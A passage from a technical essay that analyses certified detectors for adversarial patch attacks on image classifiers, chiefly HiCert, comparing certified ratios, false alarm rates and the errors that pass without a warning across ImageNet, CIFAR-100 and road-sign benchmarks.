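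The theorem is that if the guarded classifier is robust on x at distance ε, the new classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x. To prove it, take any x̂ within ε/2 of x. If x̂ triggers no warning, its label is y, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If x̂ triggers a warning, the search will succeed, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and triggers none. The search may find some other image x″ first, but x″ is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Since x″ triggers no warning, its label is also y.

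Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Valid messages must be far enough apart that no detectable error turns one into another. Clean images that raise no warning correspond to valid messages, so when the lock and the padlock are one patch apart, a patch can turn one into the other without raising a warning.

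The theorem limits the share of benign images that a warning-complete detector can pass with a correct label. The detector is robust on each of these images because it flags every harmful version of any image. Their share therefore cannot exceed the share that some classifier could label correctly under attacks of half the size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best classifier trained without extra data at the time of Tramèr's paper labeled about 79% of images correctly when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A complete detector for changes of up to 8 steps that passed 90% of clean images with correct labels would have implied a large improvement in robust classification.

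The new classifier is far too slow to use, however, because the search in the second step is an intractable optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues also object to the amount of computation it needs. A practical detector could therefore exist in principle even though no practical classifier matches it. Tramèr doubts that this possibility helps much, because he knows of no way to gain robustness by using more computation. Several results suggest instead that the amount of training data limits robustness, and his construction needs no additional data.

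He tested the plausibility of 14 published detectors in this way and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. For one of these, Miller and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of 75%, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half the distance. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

Tramèr concedes that the caveat applies more strongly to certified methods, because exhaustive search would certify more images than any practical proof. Even so, the certified results he compared were close. A detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 steps, and the best certified classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4 steps.

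### The theorem and patches

The theorem doesn't apply directly to patches. Tramèr explains that patch size is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. A small sticker in the top left corner and another in the bottom right each change only a small square, but a single square containing both covers nearly the whole image.

Counting patches instead of measuring them gives a distance between two images, namely the smallest number of allowed patches that together cover all their differences. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the patches that lead from x to x̂ and those that lead from x̂ to x″ together cover every difference between x and x″. Tramèr's theorem holds for any distance, so with ε = 2 it implies that a detector robust against two patches yields a slow classifier that gives the right label despite one patch.

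With one patch, ε/2 is one half, and the only image within half a patch of x is x itself, so Tramèr's theorem implies nothing about resistance to attack. Most of the research considers a single patch, and in that case the strict limit comes from pairs such as the lock and the padlock.

### Would a better classifier help?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difficulty of certifying all benign samples to imperfect deep learning models. Better classifiers should therefore bring completeness somewhat closer, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on masked copies leaves fewer openings for an attacker.

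However, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of improvement. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a standard vision transformer labelled 98.8% of clean traffic signs correctly and a masked autoencoder 97.5%. Yet for 16-pixel patches, the agreement rule certified 59.1% of the signs with the standard transformer and 82.2% with the masked autoencoder. The masked autoencoder's training on incomplete pictures probably matters more here than its accuracy on complete ones.

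If a picture shows nothing that distinguishes a combination lock from a padlock, even a perfect classifier could not tell which it is and could at best report low confidence. HiCert would then certify the combination lock more easily, but it would also warn about a padlock that looks the same.

Some hard cases are different. Each mask in the main experiments hides four times as many pixels as the patch. If the dial is too large for the patch but fits under the mask, the attacker cannot replace all of it, and the mask removes evidence the attacker would have had to leave. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future methods use this evidence. The direct remedy would be masks no larger than the patch, but this would require one for each of the 37,249 patch positions. At the speed Zhou and colleagues measured, about 4 milliseconds per masked copy, one photograph would take about two and a half minutes.

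In another hard case, a photograph labelled "flagpole" shows both a flagpole and a church. When a mask hides the flag, the classifier labels the masked copy "church" with a confidence of 0.96. HiCert counts this as a confident mistake and does not certify the image, although the picture does contain a church. The problem arises because each image is assumed to have only one correct label. Zhou and colleagues propose certification for classifiers that return several labels. Such a classifier could correctly include "church", though a sticker might still hide the flagpole and cause the classifier to miss it.

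### Would more signals help?

HiCert shows that confidence adds useful information to labels, and other signals may add more. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a detector that measures the classifier's uncertainty, using the entropy of its confidence, as a mask slides over the image. Signals like this can separate many attacked images from clean ones, but they cannot separate the genuine padlock photograph from an identical picture made by an attacker, because any calculation on identical pixels gives identical results.

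Information from outside the image, such as a map of speed limits, could settle whether a sign should read 50 or 80, provided that the attacker cannot also change the map. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking a few photographs in quick succession to deal with noisy warnings, but this helps less because a sticker on the sign appears in all of them. A series of photographs of a 50 with a well-made sticker can match a series of a genuine 80 as closely as single photographs of the two signs.

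### Would a smaller patch help?

A smaller patch gives the attacker fewer options and leaves fewer pairs of benign images one patch apart. A larger patch has the opposite effect, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that PatchCensor could verify a smaller share of inputs as the patch grew.

Lowering the limit on patch size can bring a small gain. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the patch on ImageNet from 32 pixels to 16, a quarter of the area, the share of images that the agreement rule both certified and labelled correctly rose only from 69.3% to 71.7%. A lower limit also leaves the system open to larger patches.

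Complete warning would be hard even with a patch of size zero, because the detector would still have to flag every mistake the classifier makes on clean photographs. At τ = 0.8, HiCert misses some of these mistakes.

### How strong the case is

The proofs show that if a classifier correctly labels two benign images of different classes that are one patch apart, a complete detector must raise some false alarms. They also show that a detector that uses only agreement or disagreement has to warn about everything. They do not show that every complete detector is useless, because nobody has shown that most images have a close enough neighbour in another class.

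The stronger claim rests on experience. Zhou and colleagues know of no patch detector with complete certification except a trivial one, and they call certifying all benign images challenging, not impossible. For small changes to the whole image, Zhang and colleagues achieve complete detection without warning about every input. They use a known bound on how fast the classifier's output can change, although many clean inputs may trigger warnings. For patches, Zhou and colleagues settle for "the next best option", certifying a larger share of benign images.

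## How much can be certified, and how many false alarms it costs

Even if no practical detector catches everything, developers can still measure what share of benign images they can certify and how many false alarms result. In the best published result, Zhou and colleagues bring HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet to within 0.1 percentage points of the classifier's own accuracy. At that threshold, HiCert also raises false alarms on five in six of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

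### The measures

Let S be a set of benign test images, and write #(…) for the number of images in S that meet a condition. The classifier f, the warning function w, the certification function v and the true label y₀ are as before. Zhou and colleagues use these measures:

- **Clean accuracy** = #(f(x) = y₀) / |S|
- **Certified accuracy** = #(f(x) = y₀ and v(x) = True) / |S|
- **Certified ratio** = #(v(x) = True) / |S|
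- **False alarm rate** = #(f(x) = y₀ and w(x) = True) / #(f(x) = y₀)
- **Silent accuracy** = #(f(x) = y₀ and w(x) = False) / #(w(x) = False)
- **False silent ratio** = #(f(x) ≠ y₀ and w(x) = False) / #(f(x) ≠ y₀)

Another useful measure is the certified and silent share, #(v(x) = True and w(x) = False) / |S|, which is the proportion of benign images that both reach the downstream task and have a guarantee.

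These figures have different denominators, so they are easy to misread. On ImageNet, HiCert's false alarm rate of 48.6% means it raises a warning on 48.6% of the correctly classified images, which is about 40% of all images. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but the certified ratio can, because HiCert also certifies images that the classifier gets wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether certified accuracy should count benign images that trigger a warning. According to Zhou and colleagues, the papers on Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ exclude these images, while those on PatchCensor, ViP and CrossCert include them. The choice makes a large difference for HiCert but none for one-mask agreement, because if the classifier gets an image and all its masked copies right, the predictions agree and the detector doesn't warn.

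Clean accuracy can also be compared only roughly between papers. Huang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the classifier without its detector, and they point out that earlier work on certified detection defines it differently.

### Scores before HiCert

In 2021, certified defences were still weak on large photographs. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best earlier result on ImageNet was 36.3% certified accuracy, from PatchGuard++ against patches covering 1% of the image. Defences that try to recover the right label scored between 20.5% and 32.3%. Han and colleagues thought these figures were too low for real systems, and their own detector reached 60.4%.

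The next table gives scores for patches of 2%. The later detectors use larger and better classifiers, so the improvement doesn't come from the detection rules alone.

| Detector | Type of classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ (τ = 0.5) | network with small windows | 62.9% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | network with pruned early layers | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 56.3% |
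| CrossCert | two label-recovery defences | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| PatchCensor | vision transformer | 81.8% | 69.4% |
| ViP | masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% |

Huang and colleagues adapted Minority Reports themselves, because the original needs too many runs of the classifier for photographs of this size. Their version uses a modern network and their own, much smaller set of masks.

Li and colleagues kept the agreement rule and the masks fixed and changed only the classifier network. Certified accuracy rose from 67.2% with an ordinary vision transformer to 71.4% with DeiT (a transformer trained with more data augmentation) and 74.6% with a masked autoencoder. The first two had nearly the same clean accuracy, 81.8% and 81.9%, so DeiT's training must account for most of the difference in their certified accuracy.

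Mask size matters too. When Zhou and colleagues ran one-mask agreement on their own masked autoencoder, they got 69.3%, about five points less than ViP. For a 32-pixel patch, they use 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, while Li and colleagues use 144 masks, each covering three by three tiles, or 48 pixels wide. The wider masks probably explain part of the gap, but they save time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per image, while Li and colleagues reported 0.92 seconds for the slower version of ViP.

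### HiCert on three datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on 50,000 images from ImageNet, 12,630 road signs from the German benchmark, and 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The patch was 32 pixels wide for ImageNet and the road signs, and 35 for CIFAR-100, or 2.4% of the image.

The competing rules were run with the same classifier and masks, which removes the main difficulty in comparing the older scores. The table gives certified accuracy with a masked autoencoder as the classifier, counting images that trigger warnings.

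| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Clean accuracy, for comparison | 82.5% | 90.2% | 97.5% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert beats one-mask agreement by 12.7 to 17.4 points. At τ = 0.9, it comes within a point of the clean accuracy on all three datasets. The paper's summary compares ViP's gap of 9.1 points on ImageNet with HiCert's gap of 0.1 at τ = 0.9.

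### Why road signs are hard to certify

The road signs are the easiest of the three datasets to classify, yet under one-mask agreement they are hardly easier to certify than CIFAR-100. The classifier labels 97.5% of the signs correctly, but only 74.3% are certified. For almost a quarter of the signs, it labels the whole photograph correctly but mislabels at least one masked copy.

Huang and colleagues noticed the same thing with PatchCensor and suggest that framing is the reason. A road sign fills most of its photograph, so a mask nearly always hides part of the sign, whereas in an ImageNet photograph it may hide only grass or sky. Larger masks make this worse. Against patches covering a quarter of the image, PatchCensor had a certified accuracy of 45.6% on ImageNet and 28.3% on road signs, although ImageNet has over twenty times as many classes.

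Training on incomplete pictures helps a great deal. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer on signs with random parts missing, its certified accuracy for 2% patches rose from 40.9% to 70.3%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 97%. (Another table in the same paper gives 83.7% instead of 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues use the lower figure, which comes from the detailed results.)

Without this kind of training, even an accurate classifier can have low certified coverage. The ResNet that Zhou and colleagues tested read 97.9% of clean signs correctly, but one-mask agreement certified only 42.8% even for 16-pixel patches, which cover half a percent of the image. HiCert at τ = 0.8 raised this to 80.6%, so the classifier must have had low confidence in many of the copies it misread.

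### The eight combinations

Certified accuracy measures how many correctly classified images have a guarantee, but not how many of those the downstream task can use. Counting the usable images requires the combinations of correctness, warning and certification from the first section. The next table compares the detectors on ImageNet with a 2% patch, as shares of all benign test images.

| Label correct? | Warning? | Certified? | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 | PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 |
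|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 69.3% | 42.4% | 13.7% | 42.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0% | 39.6% | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| yes | yes | no | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| yes | no | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0% | 11.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| no | yes | no | 10.9% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| no | no | no | 6.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 17.2% |
| no | no | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

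The measures are sums of rows. For example, HiCert's certified ratio at τ = 0.9 is 13.7 + 68.7 + 15.2, or about 97.5%.

| Measure | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 | PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ratio | 69.3% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 42.4% |
| Certified accuracy | 69.3% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| Certified and silent share | 69.3% | 42.4% | 13.7% | 42.4% |
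| False alarm rate | 16.0% | 48.6% | 83.4% | 0.7% |
| Silent accuracy | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
| False silent ratio | 37.9% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 98.3% |

As the certified ratio rises from 69.3% to 93.8% and then 97.5%, the share of images that are both certified and silent falls from 69.3% to 42.4% and then 13.7%. Every certified image reaches the downstream task with one-mask agreement, but only about one in seven does with HiCert at τ = 0.9.

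HiCert also flags many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. One-mask agreement gives no warning for 37.9% of misclassified images, compared with 6.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8, so silent accuracy rises from 91.3% to 97.5%. These figures are for benign images and don't measure silent accuracy under attack.

### Who gains and who pays

At τ = 0.8, HiCert both certifies 39.6% of the images and warns about them, even though the classifier labels them correctly. These images form two groups, and comparing the one-mask agreement and HiCert columns gives the size of each.

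About 12.7% of all test images are like the 50 km/h sign with two uncertain stray readings. One-mask agreement already warns about these images but cannot certify them. HiCert certifies them without adding any false alarms.

The remaining 26.9% resemble the sign with one correct but uncertain copy. One-mask agreement already certifies these images without a warning, so HiCert only adds a false alarm to each, as a tradeoff for certifying the first group.

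At τ = 0.9, the second group doubles to 55.6% of all test images, while the first grows only to 13.1%.

The next table shows the effect of each increase in the threshold on ImageNet results. The second column gives the rise in the certified ratio. The third gives the share of all images that are correctly classified but newly trigger a warning. Both are in percentage points.

| Change in the detector | Newly certified | New false alarms | False alarms per new certificate |
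|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement to τ = 0.5 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| τ = 0.5 to 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| τ = 0.6 to 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| τ = 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| τ = 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.7 | 28.7 | 7.8 |

At higher thresholds, each additional certificate brings more false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds as many certificates as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, but three times as many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 and found that the certified ratio and the false alarm rate both changed little up to 0.4 and then rose steadily, with the false alarm rate rising sharply above 0.8. They recommend a threshold such as 0.8 for safety-critical uses and a smaller one where false alarms matter more.

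The sharp rise reflects this classifier's confidence. Most of its correct readings of masked copies have high confidence, but often below 0.9. Each image has 36 copies, and a single one below the threshold triggers a warning.

### The opposite choice

PatchGuard++, which ignores the uncertain copies that HiCert warns about, raises a false alarm on only 0.7% of the correctly classified ImageNet images at τ = 0.8. But it certifies 42.4% of the images, and it gives no warning on 98.3% of those that the classifier gets wrong. Its silent accuracy is 82.7%, barely above the 82.5% accuracy of the classifier alone, so on benign images the absence of a warning is hardly any evidence that the label is right.

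PatchGuard++ does better with a lower threshold. At τ = 0.5, it certifies 61.4% of the images and has a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Compared with one-mask agreement, its certified ratio is 7.9 points lower and its false alarm rate is 10.4 points lower. This tradeoff could be reasonable where false alarms do a lot of harm and attacks are rare. The tradeoff is very poor at τ = 0.9, where the certified ratio is 13.7% and the false alarm rate is only half a point lower than at 0.8.

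### False alarms on other datasets

HiCert raises no warning on a correctly classified image only if every masked copy has the true label with a confidence of at least τ. Apart from copies whose confidence is exactly τ, these are the images that PatchGuard++ certifies. So, for the same classifier, masks and threshold,

HiCert's false alarm rate = 1 − (PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy / clean accuracy).

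For ImageNet at τ = 0.8, this gives 1 − 42.4/82.5 = 48.6%, as in the table above. The formula converts the published certified accuracies of PatchGuard++ into false alarm rates for HiCert on other datasets. It also works for one-mask agreement, with that detector's own certified accuracy.

| Dataset | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16.0% | 48.6% | 83.4% |
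| CIFAR-100 | 16.9% | 42.4% | 79.2% |
| Road signs | 23.8% | 44.5% | 59.1% |

At τ = 0.8, each added point of certified accuracy brings a similar rise in the false alarm rate across datasets, but at τ = 0.9 the rise is much smaller for road signs. On the road sign dataset, the step to 0.9 raises certified accuracy by 4.9 points and the false alarm rate by 14.6 points. Even so, a car using HiCert at τ = 0.9 would reject well over half of the clean signs it had read correctly.

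### Other classifiers

The effect of a 0.8 threshold also depends on the classifier. The table shows results for a 2% patch on ImageNet, with false alarm rates calculated as above.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | One-mask agreement: certified ratio | HiCert, τ = 0.8: certified ratio | HiCert, τ = 0.8: certified and silent | HiCert, τ = 0.8: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 82.5% | 69.3% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
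| Vision transformer | 81.7% | 64.9% | 74.7% | 57.8% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels of the last two classifiers when reporting the figures for HiCert and PatchGuard++, and the table corrects this. As printed, with the ResNet, PatchGuard++ would certify 57.8% of images and one-mask agreement would certify only 55.9%. This is impossible, because every image that PatchGuard++ certifies also meets the agreement rule.

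The certified ratio of 93.8% is thus for HiCert with the masked autoencoder. For a quarter of the images, the vision transformer misclassifies at least one masked copy with a confidence of 0.8 or more, compared with about 6% of the images for the masked autoencoder. The transformer is also more confident when it is right, so HiCert raises fewer false alarms with it.

With the masked autoencoder at τ = 0.5, HiCert certifies 81.6% of the images with a false alarm rate of 25.6%, which is better on both counts than with the transformer at τ = 0.8. So the transformer isn't a better choice for someone who wants fewer false alarms. Developers who copy a threshold from one classifier to another may get a very different detector from the one they expected.

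A larger network isn't necessarily better either. Huang and colleagues compared three sizes of vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The smallest had the highest certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy than the other two. They suspect that it had overfitted less and so performed better when tiles were missing.

### Larger patches and more patches

Every detector in this section certifies fewer images as the patch grows. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for fine-tuned PatchCensor and for ViP.

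| Largest patch, as share of the image | PatchCensor | ViP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| 2.0% | 69.4% | 74.6% |
| 8.2% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| 25.0% | 45.6% | 53.4% |

PatchCensor's silent accuracy rises over the same range, from 90.0% to 94.6%, but the share of images without a warning falls from 81.9% to 48.2%. Huang and colleagues take the rise in accuracy as a sign that the detector remains useful against large patches, because it stays accurate whenever it raises no warning. However, the remaining images are the ones the classifier can recognise with a large part missing, so it is not surprising that it usually gets them right.

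HiCert appears to lose little certified accuracy as patches get larger. Zhou and colleagues increased the patch from 16 to 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, using the masked autoencoder on ImageNet with τ = 0.8. HiCert kept more than 90% of its original certified accuracy, which was 82.1%. One-mask agreement kept 65.6% of its original certified accuracy, and PatchGuard++ kept 48.3%.

We can calculate the change in HiCert's false alarm rate from the figure for PatchGuard++. PatchGuard++ started at 45.1%, so it ended at about 22%, and by the formula above HiCert's false alarm rate rose from 45% to about 74%. Wider masks make the classifier less confident in its predictions, so HiCert issues more warnings, while its certified accuracy barely changes.

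The advantage is also smaller with other classifiers. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, HiCert kept only 62.7% of its certified accuracy at 112 pixels, and one-mask agreement kept 50.5%.

HiCert can also handle two patches by putting two masks on each copy, and it can handle a patch of any rectangular shape. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the total patch area limited to 1% of the image.

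| Allowed attack | Certified ratio | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 94.1% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 92.2% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 90.1% | 61.2% |

The HiCert paper describes the increase in false alarms as modest. For the two squares, false alarms rise by 14 points, while the certified ratio falls by only four. Li and colleagues found that ViP's certified accuracy was 42.0% against two patches of up to about 17 pixels each, roughly half its score against one. A harder attack mainly reduces the number of certificates under the agreement rule, whereas under HiCert it mainly increases false alarms.

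HiCert can run with less computation than these experiments used. Zhou and colleagues cut the number of masks from 36 to 4 by making each one larger, and the time per image fell from 155 to 20 milliseconds. The certified ratio hardly changed, and the false alarm rate rose by about 5%.

### Can a detector raise its score by warning more?

The trivial detector, which warns about everything, has a certified ratio of 100%. Its certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy, so the gap between the two is zero, slightly better than HiCert's 0.1 points at τ = 0.9. So neither a high certified ratio nor a small gap shows that a detector is good.

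HiCert at τ = 0.9 is fairly close to trivial. It gives 82.4% of the images a correct label and a certificate, but warns about most of them. Some papers leave warned images out of certified accuracy, and doing so changes the ranking completely. One-mask agreement keeps its 69.3%, HiCert falls to 42.4% at τ = 0.8 and 13.7% at τ = 0.9, and PatchGuard++ scores exactly the same as HiCert at the same thresholds.

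Leaving out warned images is also flawed, because it rates HiCert and PatchGuard++ as equally good even though HiCert protects the 39.6% of images for which PatchGuard++ gives no guarantee. That protection holds even if the clean image also triggers a warning.

The share of images that are certified cannot substitute for the share of clean images that pass without a warning, or vice versa, so certifying more images is a sound goal only if researchers report both shares. Zhou and colleagues report both for ImageNet, but they call the false alarm rate a secondary measure and compare classifiers and patch sizes by certified accuracy, which does not show the rise in warnings.

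Researchers who work on detectors without certificates usually report detection rates and false alarm rates together. *SpaNN* (2025), which proposes a detector for several patches, plots one against the other as the detection threshold varies. On such a plot, a detector that warned about everything would appear at the corner where both rates are 100%. A plot of certified ratio against false alarm rate would make the false alarms of certified detectors equally visible, and it would allow comparisons at equal false alarm rates instead of equal values of τ.

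### The case for accepting the warnings

Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that HiCert relies on indiscriminate warnings. They reply mainly that safety normally comes before throughput in safety-critical systems, citing nuclear power plants, where production stops for maintenance, and earthquake warning systems, where many false alerts are tolerated. They also argue that certified detection has always worked this way, with certified accuracy lower than clean accuracy because researchers exclude the less reliable images.

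The comparison with earthquakes is only partly fair, because a false earthquake alert wastes a few minutes and such alerts are rare compared with the hours in which nothing happens. HiCert at τ = 0.8 would interrupt a checkpoint for nearly half of the people it had identified correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback and on how likely an attack is, so giving safety priority isn't enough to decide it.

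Zhou and colleagues also reply, more specifically, that HiCert's extra warnings fall disproportionately on mistakes. At τ = 0.8, HiCert retains 61.2% of the images that one-mask agreement correctly labels, certifies and passes without a warning, but only 16.7% of the misclassified images that one-mask agreement lets through.

The reply holds up at this threshold. About 17% of the images that HiCert newly warns about are misclassified, twice the proportion among all the images that one-mask agreement passes without a warning. But for the warnings added between 0.8 and 0.9, the proportion is only about 3%, close to the 2.5% expected from warning at random among the images still without a warning. These last warnings still add some certificates, but they are close to useless for catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

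### An attack on the detectors

Certificates describe the worst case, so Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors to see what happens in practice. They believe they were the first to do this for certified patch detectors. They ran the attack mentioned earlier on 500 images per dataset, with 80 random starts of 150 steps each. The patches were 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, and the classifier was the masked autoencoder.

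After every step, all the detectors checked the current image, with HiCert and PatchGuard++ run at five thresholds. A detector failed on an image if any harmful version of it passed without a warning. A detector's defence success ratio is the share of the 500 images on which it did not fail.

One-mask agreement failed on more than a quarter of the ImageNet photographs at every patch size. It failed on 18.6% to 27.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and on 6.8% to 18.8% of the road signs. HiCert failed on fewer than a fifth of the images in every combination of dataset and patch size. In one comparison, HiCert's success ratio at τ = 0.8 was 94%, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement and at most 49.4% for PatchGuard++ at the same threshold.

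The theorem rules out failure on certified images, so the experiment is informative only about the others. On ImageNet, the success ratios were close to the certified ratios, so even this attack could defeat the detectors on most of the images they could not certify. The missing certificates there reflect real weaknesses more than excessive caution in the proof. The gap between the two ratios was wider for road signs.

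For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used the same attack on every detector, designed without using any information about the detectors. It was optimized only to change the label of the whole image, and it got past a detector when the masked copies happened to agree with the new label. Getting past HiCert also requires every copy's confidence to reach the threshold, and the attack was not designed to raise those confidences. An attacker who knew the rule could optimize for the copies' labels and confidences too. HiCert's success ratio against the best attack would therefore lie between its certified ratio and the success ratio measured here.

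Han and colleagues tested an informed attack on ScaleCert, which searches for a patch among the strongest signals in the network's early layers. They trained patches with a penalty for producing strong signals there. With the heaviest penalty, the detector's rate of correctly identifying the patched region fell to 82.1%, but the patches' success rate in fooling the classifier also fell sharply, to 7.9%. The attacker therefore faced a trade-off between evading detection and fooling the classifier. Nobody has tested whether a similar trade-off exists for HiCert's uncertified images.

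The success ratio also overstates the detector's contribution, because it counts an image as defended even when the classifier resisted the attack and the label never changed. It does not include false alarms, so the trivial detector would score 100% in this experiment too.

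## What a downstream task may conclude when no warning comes

Suppose a car's speed control receives the label "100 km/h" and no warning. A label that comes without a warning is a silent output. Certified ratios and false alarm rates describe thousands of labelled test images, but the speed control must decide whether to speed up from one photograph whose true label is unknown.

### No certificate for the sign ahead

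HiCert's certification function needs the true label, which the car doesn't have. If the car used the classifier's label for the whole photograph instead, the function would certify every output that came without a warning, including every successful attack, because HiCert withholds a warning only if every masked copy has that same label with a confidence of at least τ. Suppose an attacker has got past HiCert with the 50 km/h sign that had a stray reading at 0.85. The classifier now labels all nine masked copies 100 with high confidence, so the function would certify the sign as a genuine 100.

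If no warning comes for a single photograph, and any patch it contains is within the limit, then either the label is right or the photograph the camera would have taken without the patch is uncertified, but the car cannot determine which.

Under HiCert and one-mask agreement, when a benign image produces no warning, all its masked copies agree with its predicted label, so that label is correct exactly when the image is certified. Finding out whether an untouched sign is certified is then as hard as finding out whether its label is right.

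The developer, who has labelled test images, can at least estimate how often the absence of a warning is misleading. The bounds below follow from the definition of certified detection, though Zhou and colleagues do not derive them. The numbers come from applying these bounds to the published results for patches of about 2%.

### How often an attack gets through

Suppose an attacker puts one allowed patch on a benign image x. If x is certified, every harmful version triggers a warning, so a wrong label can pass in silence only if x is uncertified. Hence

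P(wrong label and no warning | attacked) ≤ P(x uncertified | attacked).

If attacks fall on inputs at random, attacked images are as likely to be certified as any others, so the right-hand side is 1 minus the certified ratio. On ImageNet, that value is 6.2% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 30.7% for one-mask agreement.

For road signs, the certified ratio is at least as high as the certified accuracy, so at most 8.3% of randomly attacked signs could receive a wrong label without a warning from HiCert at τ = 0.8. For one-mask agreement, the limit is 25.7%.

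The real figures may be lower, because attacks fail on some uncertified images. But the worst case is realistic for one-mask agreement on ImageNet, where attacks succeeded on almost all the uncertified images.

These figures are shares of the attacked inputs. The relevant figure for the speed control is the share of wrong outputs among those that come without a warning, which also depends on how common attacks are.

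### How many silent outputs are wrong

Suppose 10,000 inputs resemble the ImageNet test images and an attacker alters a random 1% of them. The table shows how many labels reach the downstream task in the worst case.

| | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked, wrong and silent (at most) | 31 | 6 |
| Unattacked inputs | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Unattacked, wrong and silent | 653 | 109 |
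| Unattacked, right and silent | 6,861 | 4,198 |
| All silent outputs | 7,545 | 4,313 |
| Share of silent outputs that are wrong (at most) | 9.1% | 2.7% |

The worst case assumes that all the remaining attacked inputs trigger warnings. If some of them passed with a correct label, they would only lower the share of wrong labels among the inputs that pass.

Most of the wrong labels are ordinary misclassifications that no attack caused, including 109 of HiCert's 115. Without any attacks, 2.5% of HiCert's outputs without a warning would still be wrong, compared with 8.7% for one-mask agreement.

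The general formula needs four quantities. Let a be the share of inputs attacked and r the certified ratio. Let s be the share of benign images that trigger no warning, and e the share that trigger no warning and have a wrong label. Then

share of silent outputs that are wrong ≤ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)e] / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s].

The next table gives the bound for ImageNet at several attack rates.

| Share of inputs attacked | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 |
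|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| all | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is compatible with a certified ratio of 93.8%. If an attacker alters all 10,000 inputs, at most 620 wrong labels get past HiCert at τ = 0.8. But the guarantee does not prevent the attacker from making the other 9,380 inputs trigger warnings, so the downstream task could receive only 620 labels, all of them wrong.

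The ranking of the two HiCert columns also changes with the share of inputs that attackers alter. Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the number of attacks that can succeed by more than half, but it removes about two thirds of the correct silent outputs. Once attackers alter more than roughly a quarter of the inputs, a silent output at τ = 0.9 may be less trustworthy than one at τ = 0.8, even though fewer attacks can succeed. A city counting accidents would want fewer successful attacks, but when a car has to rely on a single label, the share of wrong labels matters more.

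A test set of benign images supplies r, s and e, but not a, so the developer has to use other evidence to estimate how common attacks will be. An estimate made for a quiet road may be useless at a border checkpoint.

### An attacker who chooses the scene

An attacker can choose which images to attack. If none of them is certified, the right-hand side of the first inequality is 1, and every attack may succeed no matter how high the certified ratio is.

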